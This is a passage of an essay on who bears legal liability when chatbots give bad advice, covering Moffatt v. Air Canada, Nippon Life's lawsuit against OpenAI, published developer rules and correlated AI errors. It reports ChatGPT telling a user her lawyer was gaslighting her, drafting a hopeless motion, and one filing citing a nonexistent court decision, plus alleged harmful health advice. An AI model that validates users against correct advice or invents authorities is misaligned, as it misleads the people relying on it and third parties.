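In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024) took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

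The ruling seems right, but it comes from a small claims tribunal and concerns a company's answer to a customer about its own prices. The customer, Moffatt, was also the one who lost money. Responsibility is harder to assign when a chatbot gives a user bad advice and the user harms somebody else by following it.

### Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI

An American lawsuit raises that problem. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and gave up her right to pursue it further. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she couldn't. The account below is one-sided because it comes from the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March.

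Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. The reply was yes. She fired him and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. A judge denied the motion in February 2025, saying that second thoughts were not a valid reason. She also filed dozens of other documents in that case and a new one, and one document cited a court decision that doesn't exist. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, practising law without a licence, and helping Dela Torre abuse the courts. It wants $10.3 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026).

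In May OpenAI asked the judge to end the case. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), it argued that the complaint should be directed at people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions. This is the defence of the intervening choice, and it has some force, since nobody made Dela Torre file anything and her lawyer had told her the truth. But on Nippon Life's account, ChatGPT gave her a reason to stop believing him. It also wrote the motion, which makes it more like a planner than an adviser.

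The contract claim has a different weakness, because Nippon Life has to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. The complaint states that ChatGPT was "aware" of the settlement because she had described it in the conversation, but presumably nobody at OpenAI had heard of her. ChatGPT isn't a legal person, so Nippon Life may need the court to treat the information in that conversation as OpenAI's knowledge. Courts often treat an employer as knowing what a human employee learns at work, but it is uncertain whether they will do the same for a chatbot that has millions of conversations a day.

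The Stanford article avoids this difficulty by treating the chatbot as a badly designed product. A court would then ask what OpenAI had built it to do, not what anyone knew about Dela Torre. This seems a better approach for AI advisers in general, because evidence about a design is easier to find than evidence about a chatbot's state of mind.

The claim about practising law may depend on which law Nippon Life used. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) says the obvious fit is a 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services. Nippon Life relied instead on an older law aimed at unlicensed individuals. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

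A victory for Nippon Life could also hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. Pepper worried about clients whose only lawyer refuses to help them, and a chatbot that explains the law for free partly solves this problem. If OpenAI had to pay whenever a user filed a hopeless motion, it might stop its chatbot from answering legal questions, including the ones it answers well. The court could limit this damage by distinguishing between explaining the law and encouraging someone to ignore a correct legal opinion.

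Users have also begun to sue over harm to themselves. A Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If he can prove this, his case is closer to Moffatt's, because he both relied on the answer and suffered the harm. New York legislators have considered a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue, as *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports.

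### The developers' own rules

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including when other people could cause harm with a model's help. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat harm it causes directly as worse than harm that occurs through a third party's free actions. It also asks Claude to consider how likely and severe the harm is, how much its help adds to what is freely available, and whether it would be a distant or direct cause.

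This resembles a mild version of the autonomy doctrine, in which harm counts for less when the user chooses freely, but still counts. Arguing that the help is freely available elsewhere is the same excuse as saying that someone else would have written the memo, and it has the same limits. If every developer reasons that criminals could get the same help from a competitor's model, they will all provide it.

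Anthropic also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the best answer for all of them. Some help is so dangerous that Claude should refuse to give it even if only one user in a million would misuse it. Human lawyers rarely need to think like this, because they can usually ask their client what the advice is for.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI tells its models not to help users who reveal that they intend something illegal, and never to help with the most serious harms, such as creating biological weapons. On legal, medical and financial questions, the models should provide information without giving advice that requires a licence.

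Information is hard to keep separate from advice. A permissive opinion is mostly information that a rule doesn't forbid something. When Dela Torre uploaded her own lawyer's letter, almost any useful reply would have been specific to her case.

The two documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, which isn't always how the models behave. They also don't determine who should compensate a victim. But a developer that has written rules about users who hurt other people can't easily claim that it never foresaw such users.

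### One mistake, many clients

An AI system that misreads a clause may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, while a human lawyer who makes that mistake misleads one client or perhaps a few. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18 percent of court filings by people without lawyers, so a few systems may already be advising many people.

Suppose 1,000 companies have to interpret the clause about human direction. If each asks a different lawyer, and each lawyer independently has a 5 percent chance of getting it wrong, about 50 companies will receive bad advice. If they all ask one AI system that gives them all the same interpretation, and that interpretation has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the expected number is still 50, but either all 1,000 companies will receive bad advice or none will.

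The second situation is usually worse. If criminals shut down one hospital, ambulances can drive to the next, unless that one is down too. An insurer can pay for 50 scattered mistakes more easily than for 1,000 at once.

Shared mistakes are also harder to notice. With 1,000 lawyers, an executive who receives a bad memo will probably meet someone whose lawyer disagreed. If each lawyer has a one in 20 chance of being wrong, the chance that two independent lawyers are both wrong is one in 400. Human lawyers aren't fully independent, since they attend similar law schools and have similar reasons to please their clients. But asking the same AI system again leaves the chance of error at one in 20, and asking a different product built on the same model may do the same. An executive who hears that every competitor's AI system gave the same answer may feel reassured, although all the answers have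 the same source.

Anthropic's constitution notes that copies of a model tend to make the same choices and that their mistakes add up. This gives developers a responsibility that no single lawyer has, which is to look for repeated mistakes without waiting for a client to complain. Each client sees only one answer, which may look sensible, while the developer can compare thousands and test the system on questions with known answers.

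A developer can also correct a mistake much faster than a profession can, because it needs to fix only one system. But that doesn't help clients who have already acted on the wrong answer. A lawyer who discovers that her memo was wrong ought to call her client. A developer may have deleted the conversation to protect the user's privacy, or may not know which answers people relied on. It can at least announce the mistake publicly, as a carmaker does in a recall, so that companies with the old memo on file can learn that it was wrong.
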